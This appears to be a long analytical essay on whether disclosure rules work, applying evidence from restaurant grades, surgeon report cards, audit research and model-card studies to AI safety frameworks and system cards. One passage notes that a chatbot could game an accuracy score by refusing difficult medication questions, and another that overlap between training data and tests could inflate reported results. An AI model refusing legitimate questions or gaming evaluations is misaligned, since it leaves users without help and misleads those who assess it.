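The cycle begins when a diner notices a restaurant's hygiene grade, understands it and acts on it, perhaps by avoiding a restaurant with a C. The owner then has to notice that he is losing customers and work out that the grade is the reason. If cleaning the kitchen costs him less than the lost business, he cleans it, the next inspector gives him a better grade, and the diner comes back. The cycle can break at any step. The diner may not see the grade, or the restaurant with the C may be the only one in town. The owner may blame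 the weather for the lost customers, or find it easier to charm the inspector than to clean the kitchen.

The three authors' Transparency Policy Project says new information has to become part of how both users and disclosers routinely make decisions. The main obstacles it lists are people's cognitive limits, firms that game the system and users who have no real choice. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would recognise all of these, but the two sides disagree about whether a well-designed law can overcome them. The cycle can work with far less reading than Chris Consumer does, because a restaurant owner may clean his kitchen after losing one customer in twenty.

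### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens on three consecutive evenings. A month later the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants post their inspection grades, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had already been visiting for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the results.

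Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied restaurant hygiene grade cards using inspection records, sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. The cards raised hygiene scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%.

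The last of these findings made restaurant grading famous. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly thirty jurisdictions that later adopted grading, from New York City to South Korea. In 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the fall in illness.

Ho and colleagues had believed the finding until they discovered a problem with it while planning a trial in Seattle. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the period Jin and Leslie studied. The outbreak peaked around 1994 and seems to have come mainly from a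 single egg ranch. It had largely spared the north of the state, so much of the improvement in Los Angeles came from the end of the outbreak.

In 1998, the year the cards appeared, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's statistical model as if the other counties of Southern California had introduced grading, and they got an effect of about the same size. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties instead of with the whole state, the effect of grading disappeared.

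In their 2019 reply, Jin and Leslie concede that the decline in Los Angeles is insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that Southern California covers 55,000 square miles, and that the supposed benefit appears everywhere at full strength in the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited most of Los Angeles County's roughly 20,000 restaurants. The outbreak is a much better explanation for the decline.

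Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, so these still stand, but the scores are harder to interpret without the illness finding. Jin and Leslie knew that scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient once a bad grade could cost an owner money, and they relied on the hospital data to rule this out. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when grading began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but it is now uncertain how much of that rise came from cleaner kitchens. An earlier study by Ho, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), examined over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how officials designed and ran grading. In New York, the grade depended heavily on which inspector visited.

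Restaurant hygiene scores show that people use simple information when it reaches them at the right moment. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put the scores on restaurants' pages. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A pop-up alert for restaurants with the worst scores cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to get a second one.

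### Surgeons and their sickest patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. These rates are highly relevant to patients, but surgeons can lower their rate either by operating better or by operating on healthier people. Although the states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, no adjustment accounts for everything a surgeon notices when examining a patient.

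In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme, to study all elderly patients at risk of heart surgery, including those who never had an operation. Surgical statistics leave out patients whom surgeons turn away, so refusing high-risk patients would make the published death rate look better.

Dranove and colleagues found that health care report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals. More of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes may be better equipped for complex cases. But surgeons and hospitals also became choosier about whom they treated. On balance, the report cards led to more spending and worse health, particularly for sicker patients. The researchers conclude that the report cards reduced welfare "at least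 in the short run", which leaves open the possibility that surgeons later improved.

The public read very little of what was disclosed. In a survey that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, under 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon. But the surgeons knew their ratings and changed their behaviour, so a disclosure can still do harm when the public doesn't read it.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

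Financial advisers, doctors and researchers often have to say when they stand to gain from their advice. The disclosure is short, true and easy to understand, so it avoids most of the problems with privacy policies.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. One person guessed the value of the coins in a jar and earned more for an accurate guess. Another, who had seen the jar more closely, gave advice. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and only some of their listeners were told this. Advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed, and Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. An adviser may expect the listener to discount his advice and inflate it to compensate. He may also feel free to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. Listeners did discount the advice, but not enough.

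The same researchers explored these mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sunita Sah repeated that work in 2019 and found little or no sign that disclosure affected the people receiving advice, according to a summary of replications of Cain and colleagues. People who heard a disclosure did not discount the advice more than people who heard none, although disclosure is meant to put them on their guard.

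Laboratory experiments may overstate or understate the harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experiments disagree, and that some find less harm when advisers face feedback, sanctions or professional norms. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A biased doctor usually believes her own advice, and her patient has no easy way to check it afterwards.

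Evidence from medical practice is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies of laws that expose drug companies' payments to doctors. In Massachusetts, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic, after disclosure began. The federal law of 2012 barely changed the average payment, but companies paid more money to fewer doctors. In states that posted payments publicly, payments fell for doctors who had taken less than $100 and rose for those who had taken more. Perhaps doctors with small payments decided the money wasn't worth the embarrassment, while the rest felt that taking more would do little further harm to their reputations.

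Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of medical research in which some people took a researcher's financial stake in a trial as a good sign, reasoning that he would want the trial done well. The disclosure was accurate and they understood it, but it raised their trust when it should have made them more careful. System cards also come from an interested party, and readers who know that may still not discount them enough.

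### Pollution registers

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release each year, and the government publishes the figures. Few of a factory's neighbours study them, but journalists can use them to rank the worst polluters in a state, and campaign groups can take the rankings to shareholders' meetings. Managers who had never added up their plants' emissions also have to do so to comply.

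Reported releases fell sharply over the register's first decade, which made it a favourite example for supporters of disclosure. The fall suggests that disclosure worked, but it is weaker evidence than the restaurant study seemed to provide, and that study's finding did not hold up when re-examined. Factories supply their own figures, many of them estimates, so a new calculation method can lower the reported total even if actual releases stay the same. Governments were also tightening other environmental rules in the same years. The register does show one way disclosure can work without a well-informed public, provided that a few people can use the figures to embarrass the company or cost it money.

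### Which conditions do AI disclosures meet?

The successes and failures differ in four ways. Disclosures do better if they contain a simple measure that readers can compare across companies, such as a letter grade. Privacy policies contain no such measure. Disclosures also do better if they arrive when someone is about to decide. Diners see the grade at the restaurant door, whereas colleges delivered printed crime reports to students who had already moved into their dormitories. Readers also need a real alternative, which a patient in an ambulance lacks, unlike a diner on a busy street. Finally, somebody must be able to check the outcome. The Los Angeles restaurant grades had an advantage here because county inspectors awarded them, while factories and colleges report their own results.

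These conditions come from a handful of cases, and meeting them does not guarantee that a disclosure will work. Restaurant grades meet them about as well as any disclosure does, but there is still no good evidence that the grades prevented illness in Los Angeles. Most AI disclosures meet fewer of the conditions than restaurant grades do.

| Disclosure | Simple, comparable measure? | Decision close at hand? | Real alternative? | Outcome someone can check? |
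|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene grade | Yes | Yes | Usually | Hygiene yes, illness barely |
| Safety frameworks and risk summaries (California, New York, Illinois) | No, each developer sets its own thresholds | No | None for bystanders | Hardly, without access to the company |
| Public summary of training content (EU) | Common template, but no score | Rarely | Yes, for users who can switch | Hardly, because only the developer knows the data |
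| Technical information for client companies (EU) | Not necessarily | Yes, when choosing a model | Yes | Yes, by testing the model |
| Bias audit of hiring software (New York City) | Yes, selection rates | Yes, when applying | Often only by not applying | Only with the employer's data |
| Labels that say AI was used | Yes, but silent on quality | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The EU's information for client companies comes out best. A firm choosing a model for its customer-service software has staff who can read the documents, several suppliers to choose from and a contract to withhold, and it can run its own tests before it signs. The public is in a much weaker position, especially with the safety frameworks, which deal with the gravest risks. A person who dislikes a developer's threshold for catastrophic risk cannot escape that risk by moving elsewhere. The frameworks could still work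 as the pollution register may have, through employees, journalists and state officials, but those readers would need figures they could compare across companies.

Outcomes also won't show whether developers' safety frameworks work. Los Angeles averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s. When Ho and colleagues planned their Seattle trial, they found that admissions fluctuated so much that even a 20% improvement would be hard to detect. Safety frameworks are meant to prevent events far rarer than food poisoning, so a year without a catastrophe doesn't show whether a company was careful or lucky.

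For ordinary errors, a disclosure that meets all four conditions is easy to imagine. Independent pharmacists could test every popular chatbot on the same questions about medicines, and each company could be required to show its score beside the answer. The daughter could switch to a better chatbot in a minute. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might adjust their behaviour to get the best grade even if its criteria were wrong for them, and that customers who want different things would interpret a single grade differently. Both warnings apply to chatbots. The surgeons had already shown how the first problem arises. A chatbot can avoid mistakes about doses by refusing the difficult questions, which are those about old men who take several drugs at once.

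## Why do organisations write disclosures defensively?

British universities' references for their students have become less useful to employers because the people who write them have become more cautious. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, describes letters so bland that employers hire consultants to look into candidates instead. A lecturer can truthfully write that a student "completed her coursework on time" without taking any risk, whereas she may take legal action if he calls her brilliant but careless.

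Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, explains this caution by separating two risks. The primary risk in auditing a company is that its accounts are badly wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power thinks professions, insurers and governments have come to devote more and more of their effort to secondary risk. With the medicines chatbot, the primary risk is that the father takes a wrong dose, and the secondary risk is that the company gets the blame. Testing the chatbot on more questions about drugs reduces both risks, while a line telling users to consult a doctor mostly reduces the second.

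Power doubts that fear of lawsuits is the main reason organisations write defensively. He expected a change in auditors' liability to reduce defensive writing only slightly, because caution had become part of how organisations work and no firm gains by giving it up alone. In 2004, when American companies were about to start reporting on their internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, he predicted that reports by auditors and others would default to "defensive, uninformative wording". He offered little data for any of this, and a habit of caution would be hard to separate from a fear of being sued.

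### Checking the paperwork instead of the work

The lecture grew out of Power's best-known work, *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), first published in 1997. The book describes how auditing has spread since the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching, the environment and many other fields. Inspectors cannot watch every lesson or operation, so they ask whether the school or hospital has a good system for checking itself. The school or hospital then keeps records to show that its system works, and the inspectors read them. Each step saves time, but no outsider ends up observing a lesson or an operation.

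Dutch ministries went through these steps in a few years. Troupin, Put and colleagues (2010), in *Public Audit Systems*, describe how internal auditors had to vouch for annual reports on each ministry's performance. When the government worried about the burden, it had managers state in writing that their department was "in control", and had auditors mainly examine that statement. British financial regulation gave companies a similar reason to care about their systems. Power notes that the regulator inspected a firm less if it judged the firm's controls to be good.

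Power describes two ways this can go wrong. The first is decoupling, where an organisation keeps the paperwork separate from the practice. A school might ask one deputy head to write all the policies that inspectors want to see while everybody else teaches as before. This wastes the deputy's time and gives parents false comfort, but it doesn't harm the teaching. The second is colonisation, where the practice changes to suit the paperwork. O'Neill gives examples in her Reith Lectures, such as schools that have reason to choose an easier exam syllabus even if it is educationally inferior. Auditors' own work can change in the same way. Troupin and colleagues quote an accounting scholar who describes an auditor's relief at finishing a list of more than 600 questions, and who fears that finishing the list will replace understanding the company.

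An AI developer's safety framework could fail in either way. If it is decoupled, the safety staff never open it, and readers who think it governs the company's decisions are mistaken. If it has colonised the work, staff run the tests it lists and stop looking for dangers it omits, which could make the next model less safe. An outsider would have trouble distinguishing these failures from each other or from a framework that works, because the company would publish a complete document in all three cases.

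The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made a related point about universities in *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000), where she asked what visibility conceals. Good teaching depends partly on experience and on trust between colleagues, which nobody can put in a table, and publishing a table makes whatever it omits look unimportant. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, quotes her remark that the "language of indicators takes over the language of service".

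O'Neill adds that the people who write these reports have the wrong reader in mind. A hospital's published figures are supposed to make it accountable to patients, but in practice it answers to regulators, government departments, funders and the courts. Its staff collect evidence to protect themselves against complaints, including far-fetched ones. A report written for a possible opponent in court will seem evasive to a patient.

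### Experts who have to explain themselves

In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen starts from O'Neill's remarks about evasive reports and argues that she underestimates the damage that writing for the public can do. On O'Neill's account, professionals under scrutiny do what they would have done anyway and invent a reason for the public. Nguyen thinks scrutiny can also change what they do.

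He argues that transparency towards the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts. Non-experts cannot assess many of the experts' real reasons, either because doing so takes training or because the experts cannot put them into words. For example, a skilled paediatrician can tell at a glance from a baby's skin, movements and gaze together that it needs urgent attention, but might struggle to write down how. On his account, experts therefore feel pressure to give reasons that outsiders can follow, and that pressure distorts what they say, what they do, or both.

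The extent of the distortion depends partly on how much the overseers can check for themselves. If they have to take the experts' word for everything, the experts can act on their real reasons and write down more presentable ones, as O'Neill feared. Experts have less room to do this if the overseers have their own source of information. When members of Congress complained that plays funded by the National Endowment for the Arts had sold poorly, the endowment could not dispute the box-office receipts. Nguyen suggests it could still have considered only plays likely to sell tolerably well and picked the best of them. The worst outcome is that experts adopt the public measure as their own goal. American law-school administrators at first weighed the *US News & World Report* rankings against other things they valued, but within a decade most had made their rank the main aim.

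A bad measure can look sensible to outsiders. For years the watchdog Charity Navigator rated charities largely on how little they spent on overhead, and the ratings pushed charities to cut staff they needed. Nguyen says in his summary of the paper that he used the ratings for years while knowing almost nothing about charities. The US State Department judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would score worse.

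Organisations can use numbers as defensively as vague prose. The US Army Corps of Engineers built public works for over a century without cost-benefit analysis. It adopted the method after members of Congress repeatedly accused it of favouring particular states, because a calculation was easier to defend than an engineer's judgement about several competing values. An AI developer might likewise publish an accurate, easily compared score on a well-known benchmark and leave out a tester's worry about odd behaviour she cannot yet measure, even though the worry might matter more.

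Nguyen chose his cases to show transparency at its most intrusive, but he does not want to abolish it. He thinks scrutiny is most justified when careful, well-intentioned overseers examine people who are likely to be corrupt or biased. He also discusses COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Its developers could make the predictions more accurate by using data about defendants' social and economic circumstances, but the software would then tend to recommend longer sentences for poorer people. Knowing about machine learning does not qualify anyone to judge whether that is fair.

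The same applies to a frontier developer that decides its model's remaining risk is acceptable. Its engineers know far more about the model than the public does, but they have no special knowledge of how much risk other people should bear, and the company makes money if it releases the model. By Nguyen's own standards, this is a good case for disclosure. His argument also helps predict how disclosure will go wrong. Outsiders can check very little in a safety framework, so companies can write down presentable reasons and carry on as before. Anyone with access to a model can rerun a public benchmark, so the danger with benchmarks is that staff will start working for the score.

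### The employer's filing cabinet

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied what employers did when a law set a goal without specifying how to meet it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on what counted as compliance. Employers filled the gap with things they could point to, such as an equal-opportunity office, a written policy and a complaints procedure. Edelman called these symbolic structures. They show that an employer takes the law seriously, whether or not they change whom it hires and promotes. Some did help employees, and Edelman did not say that all of them were empty.

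More surprisingly, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. They had examined about a thousand federal rulings on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. The courts gradually made the version of compliance that employers had invented part of the law. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court gave employers a partial defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment, and a written policy with a complaints procedure became the usual way to show such care.

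California's SB 53 wrote the AI industry's existing practice into law, so companies had designed the standard form of compliance before the law required it. This had advantages, since companies knew better than legislators what their disclosures could contain. But they had designed them when nobody could penalise them for leaving anything out.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

A company with excellent safety results should want to publish them in detail, whatever its rivals do. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, this incentive is enough to make companies disclose nearly everything without a law requiring it.

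Suppose each company knows the quality of its own product, on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A company can reveal its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie, because readers can verify any claim. It wants readers to think as highly of it as possible. If every company stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 50, so every company above 50 would gain by speaking up. The remaining silent companies would then all be between 0 and 50, and readers would judge them at 25. Those above 25 would now speak, and the average of the silent would fall to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by speaking, and readers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

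The result depends on disclosure being free, and later economists, among them Robert Verrecchia in 1983, worked out what happens if it is not. Let a specific disclosure cost *c* points on the same scale. For an AI developer the cost might be a precise sentence that a plaintiff's lawyer can quote, a detail that helps a rival, or a promise that the company later has to break. A company at the threshold *t* is indifferent between speaking and silence. If it speaks, readers judge it at *t* and it pays the cost, which leaves *t* − *c*. If it stays silent, readers judge it at the average of the silent companies, which lie between 0 and *t*, so it gets *t*/2. Setting the two equal gives

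*t* − *c* = *t*/2, and so *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 20, companies with a quality below 40 stay silent and readers judge them all at 20, so a company with a quality of 39 looks no better than one with a quality of 2. If disclosure costs 50, no company discloses, because even a perfect company would end up with 100 − 50 = 50, the same as it gets by staying silent. Silence then doesn't indicate a bad product. If every developer's documents are equally vague, readers cannot conclude that any one developer is hiding poor results, since those with good results may find precision too expensive.

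Unravelling also depends on suspicious readers. Suppose disclosure is free again, but a share *s* of readers assume average quality, 50, when they hear nothing, while the rest draw the right conclusion. Silence is now worth 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2 to the company at the threshold. Setting this equal to *t* gives

*t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*).

If half of all readers are this trusting, every company below about 33 stays silent and benefits from it. If all of them are, everyone below 50 does. With both a cost and trusting readers, the threshold is (100*s* + 2*c*)/(1 + *s*), and the two problems make each other worse for any cost below 50:

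| Cost of a specific disclosure | Companies that stay silent if all readers are suspicious | Companies that stay silent if half of readers assume the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None but the worst | Below 33 |
| 10 | Below 20 | Below 47 |
| 20 | Below 40 | Below 60 |
| 40 | Below 80 | Below 87 |
| 50 | All | All |

Another obstacle, which Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, is that readers cannot treat a company's silence as an admission if the company may have no information to reveal. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, noticed the same difficulty in AI documentation.

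In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin ran an experiment to test how suspicious people are of silence. In each round, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more for a high guess. If the guessers were fully suspicious, they would guess 1 whenever the first player said nothing, so everyone with a 2 or higher would show it.

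Players showed their high numbers and often hid the low ones. Guessers marked silent players down, but not by enough. The silent players had expected this and were right on average. Guessers became more suspicious when they repeatedly learned what the hidden numbers were. People who read system cards rarely find out what was left out. If the company behind the medicines chatbot has omitted how the chatbot handles combinations of drugs, the daughter may never know, and she will be no more suspicious of the next document.

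### What a legal duty changes

A law can require organisations to disclose information, and this works well when it prescribes exactly what to say. In the early 1990s, American makers of low-fat salad dressing were already printing the fat content on their labels, while most makers of the fattiest dressings were not. When nutrition labels became compulsory, makers had to state the fat content in grams and could not substitute a general statement about healthy eating. The economist Alan Mathios found that the fattiest dressings then lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, the labels should have made little difference.

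Most laws on AI safety leave the wording to the company. One developer might write, "We assess our models for dangerous capabilities and apply appropriate safeguards." Another might promise not to release any model that correctly answers more than five of forty specified questions about making a pathogen. Both have published a framework, but the first has almost none of the drawbacks of being specific, while the second has all of them. The same calculation therefore applies, with vagueness in place of silence. If the drawbacks of being specific amount to 20, developers below 40 will write the vague sentence, and the law will have made them publish a document that is no more informative than their silence was.

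A duty to publish could even make matters worse, because readers easily notice a missing document but are reassured by a long one on an official-looking template. If the duty raised the share of trusting readers from zero to half, the threshold in this example would rise from 40 to 60, and developers between those values would switch from specific statements to vague ones. Nobody has shown that AI laws have this effect, but *Complex Disclosure*, a second experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, makes it plausible. In it, the informed player had to report her number truthfully, but could give either a plain figure or a string of numbers for the other player to add up. Informed players chose the string more than half the time, and they benefited because the other players made mistakes with it.

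Penalties matter because they change how much more an organisation risks by being specific than by being vague. A fine of 15 points for vagueness would leave a specific statement at only a 5-point disadvantage and lower the threshold from 40 to 10, provided that the regulator could recognise vagueness. SB 53 partly has the opposite effect, because its rules against false statements and against departing from a published framework make a precise promise riskier than a loose one, although its good-faith exception helps. Power's remedy, a public that accepts that an honest expert judgement can turn out to be mistaken, would reduce the risk further. That is a lot to ask in the case of a catastrophe, but it is reasonable for ordinary incident reports.

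### In defence of the paperwork

Writing a report can discipline its author even if nobody reads it. The pollution register made managers add up their plants' emissions, and the researchers who proposed datasheets hoped for a similar effect on the people who create datasets. Power now accepts part of this argument, writing in 2019 that auditing is not "inherently pathological" and that record-keeping can make a value more visible within an organisation. For example, patient safety may carry more weight at a hospital's budget meeting if there is a figure for falls on the wards.

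Audits also turn up things that the organisation would rather not know. *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007) cites a 1997 Ernst & Young audit, which found lethal dangers to workers at a Nike factory in Vietnam, as an example of a company paying for unwelcome results. Troupin and colleagues cite a review of studies of government performance audits, which examine results as well as accounts. The review found that audited bodies carried out the auditors' recommendations in several cases. The studies were too flawed to support a general conclusion, but the review also found little empirical support for critics' complaints about side effects.

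Josephine Maltby objects mainly that Power avoids evidence. He declines to define an audit, so almost any checking can count as part of the audit explosion he describes, and in 2003 he urged researchers to concentrate on evidence of its "negative consequences". She cites a study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had declined. They called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that he had picked his cases by their outcome. A researcher who visits only hospitals where paperwork has caused trouble cannot learn how often it does so, or whether hospitals with less paperwork treat patients better.

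Maltby also asks who is complaining. Power's typical victim of auditing is a senior professional with years of training who wonders why nobody trusts her any more, and Maltby hears "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable" in such complaints. O'Neill and Nguyen are open to the same suspicion because both write about universities from the inside, and Nguyen once had to compile his department's assessment reports. This does not make them wrong, but Maltby is right that such critics say less about the investors, employees and creditors who lose money when an audit misses something and would like more effective checking.

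In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) responds to his critics with the model from his 2019 paper, in which people who compile records every day come to treat them as the facts, then extend the habit to new areas. This may explain why auditing persists although so many people dislike it, but it does not provide the missing comparison between audited and unaudited work.

In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces over three decades, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared the make-up of management before and after employers adopted various diversity measures. Training and performance reviews did little to increase the share of women and black employees in management. Measures that made somebody responsible for results, such as a committee or a dedicated member of staff, did considerably more. Edelman's symbolic structures therefore differ in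 what they achieve, and an observer could not have told which ones worked just by knowing that a company had adopted them.

How much a company benefits from writing a disclosure also depends on how specific it has to be. A developer must test its chatbot before it can truthfully report that the chatbot got 31 of 400 dosage questions wrong, but its lawyers can write that the company "takes accuracy seriously" without talking to an engineer. Defensive wording therefore weakens the one benefit of disclosure that doesn't depend on anyone reading it, unless the company must also keep a precise version for someone else. The EU's AI Act requires this for most general-purpose models, although a company that expects no regulator to ask for the precise version has less reason to run the tests well.

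## What do model cards and system cards say, and who uses them?

Model cards are optional on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022, or about 43%. Models with a card received 90.5% of all downloads. But well-known laboratories tend both to write cards and to attract users, so the download share does not show that anyone chose a model because of its card.

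No law required these cards, so they show what developers choose to write. Liang and colleagues used a program that recognised sections by keywords. For instance, it counted a mention of CO2 as a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
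| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Model cards usually described how the model was trained, which engineers need to know to adapt it, but most omitted the test results and known weaknesses that people need when deciding whether to use it. Liang and colleagues found performance figures in only 27% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, though some developers may have given results under another heading. The figures usually covered a whole test set, without the separate results for each group that Mitchell and colleagues had wanted.

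Sections on training became more common over time, while those on limitations and evaluation became rarer. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a growing reluctance to discuss limitations. But the number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers uploading their first experiments could have caused the trend even if no developer became less candid.

Some sections took no thought to write. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 used the standard text of two automatic model-building tools. Gebru and colleagues opposed automated answers, but software that tracks emissions probably gives a better figure than a developer's guess. Limitations are harder to automate, and in Hugging Face's own research, developers had the most trouble writing the sections on limitations and uses.

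Among the hundred most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as that the model is "not intended for production", compared with 12% across all cards. Power's theory would predict this, since the developer of a popular model has more blame to fear, but a considerate developer would do the same because a popular model reaches more strangers. Some medical models carry a warning that they are not diagnostic tools. This gives hospitals a reason not to use the models for diagnosis, but doctors can't learn from it how often the models are wrong. About half of the limitations sections for the top hundred models also described weaknesses in the data, so disclaimers had not replaced all other information.

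Those cards predate ChatGPT. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined far fewer cards, but more closely. It compiled 43 requirements, mainly from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation formats, and checked ten cards against them. Five of the cards came from a group that earlier researchers had praised, and five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

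All ten cards described the quality of the data, training or results, and six included some assessment of risk. None explained how the developer defended the model against attack or would keep checking its accuracy after release. Puhlfürß and colleagues also found few descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy, although the original model card has a section for them. They conclude that developers write mostly about capability and reliability but neglect fairness, explainability and users' autonomy.

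Ten cards are too few to support general percentages, and including praised ones should make the results look better than average. Some omissions may also be innocent. A researcher who gives away a small model may have no plan to monitor it, though readers would still be better off if the researcher said so in the card.

### Scoring the companies

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT created the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much commercial developers disclose about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores every company on the same 100 questions, with one point for each question on which the company discloses enough. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the company's main model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another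 30 concern the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

How hard a point is to earn depends on the wording of the question. In the first two editions, a company could get a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition requires the company to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. The old rule rewarded box-ticking, which is roughly why the team changed it.

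Companies averaged 40.69 points in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of earlier progress. However, the three editions differ so much that their averages are hard to compare:

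| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The team searched public documents | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports for the Index | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports, and the team compiled the other six | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.69 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, which let companies earn points by publishing facts in their reports to the Index. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 questions.

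Much of the fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies the Index covered. The four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, and several high scorers from 2024 had dropped out. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell six points, from about 55 to about 49, while the published average fell seventeen. Stricter questions could account for some or all of those six points. Only nine questions stayed the same, so nobody can separate the effect of the new questions from a real change in what companies disclose.

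Two other changes are better signs of a decline than the average. AI21 Labs published its model's training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team approached in 2024 agreed to write a report, but only 30% did in 2025. One company that refused said its staff were too busy. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so the Index does not yet show whether SB 53 and the EU's rules have changed anything.

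The top three companies in 2025 (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses. These three and Amazon, the other business-focused company, earned about five times as many points as the rest on the questions about data, labour and computing power. This fits the earlier comparison of AI disclosures, in which client companies were the best-placed readers. But four companies are weak evidence, and Amazon scored below the overall average. Another company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses.

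### What companies admit about their own models

These content studies are good at finding what developers omit, but none of them establishes whether what developers disclose is true. Liang and colleagues' program would have counted an invented accuracy figure as a reported result. A company can earn the Index's point for whistleblower protection by publishing its policy, even if its employees are too frightened to use it.

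Outsiders could check some claims by repeating the tests, but they need the developer's code and exact prompts, and Wan and colleagues found that companies often supplied too little detail. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If 300 of the 400 dosage questions had been in the medicines chatbot's training data, it could do well on the test and still answer the daughter's questions badly.

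Readers who cannot repeat a company's tests can still look for statements that hurt the company, since it rarely has a motive to invent a bad result. The long system cards of the leading developers contain quite a few such admissions.

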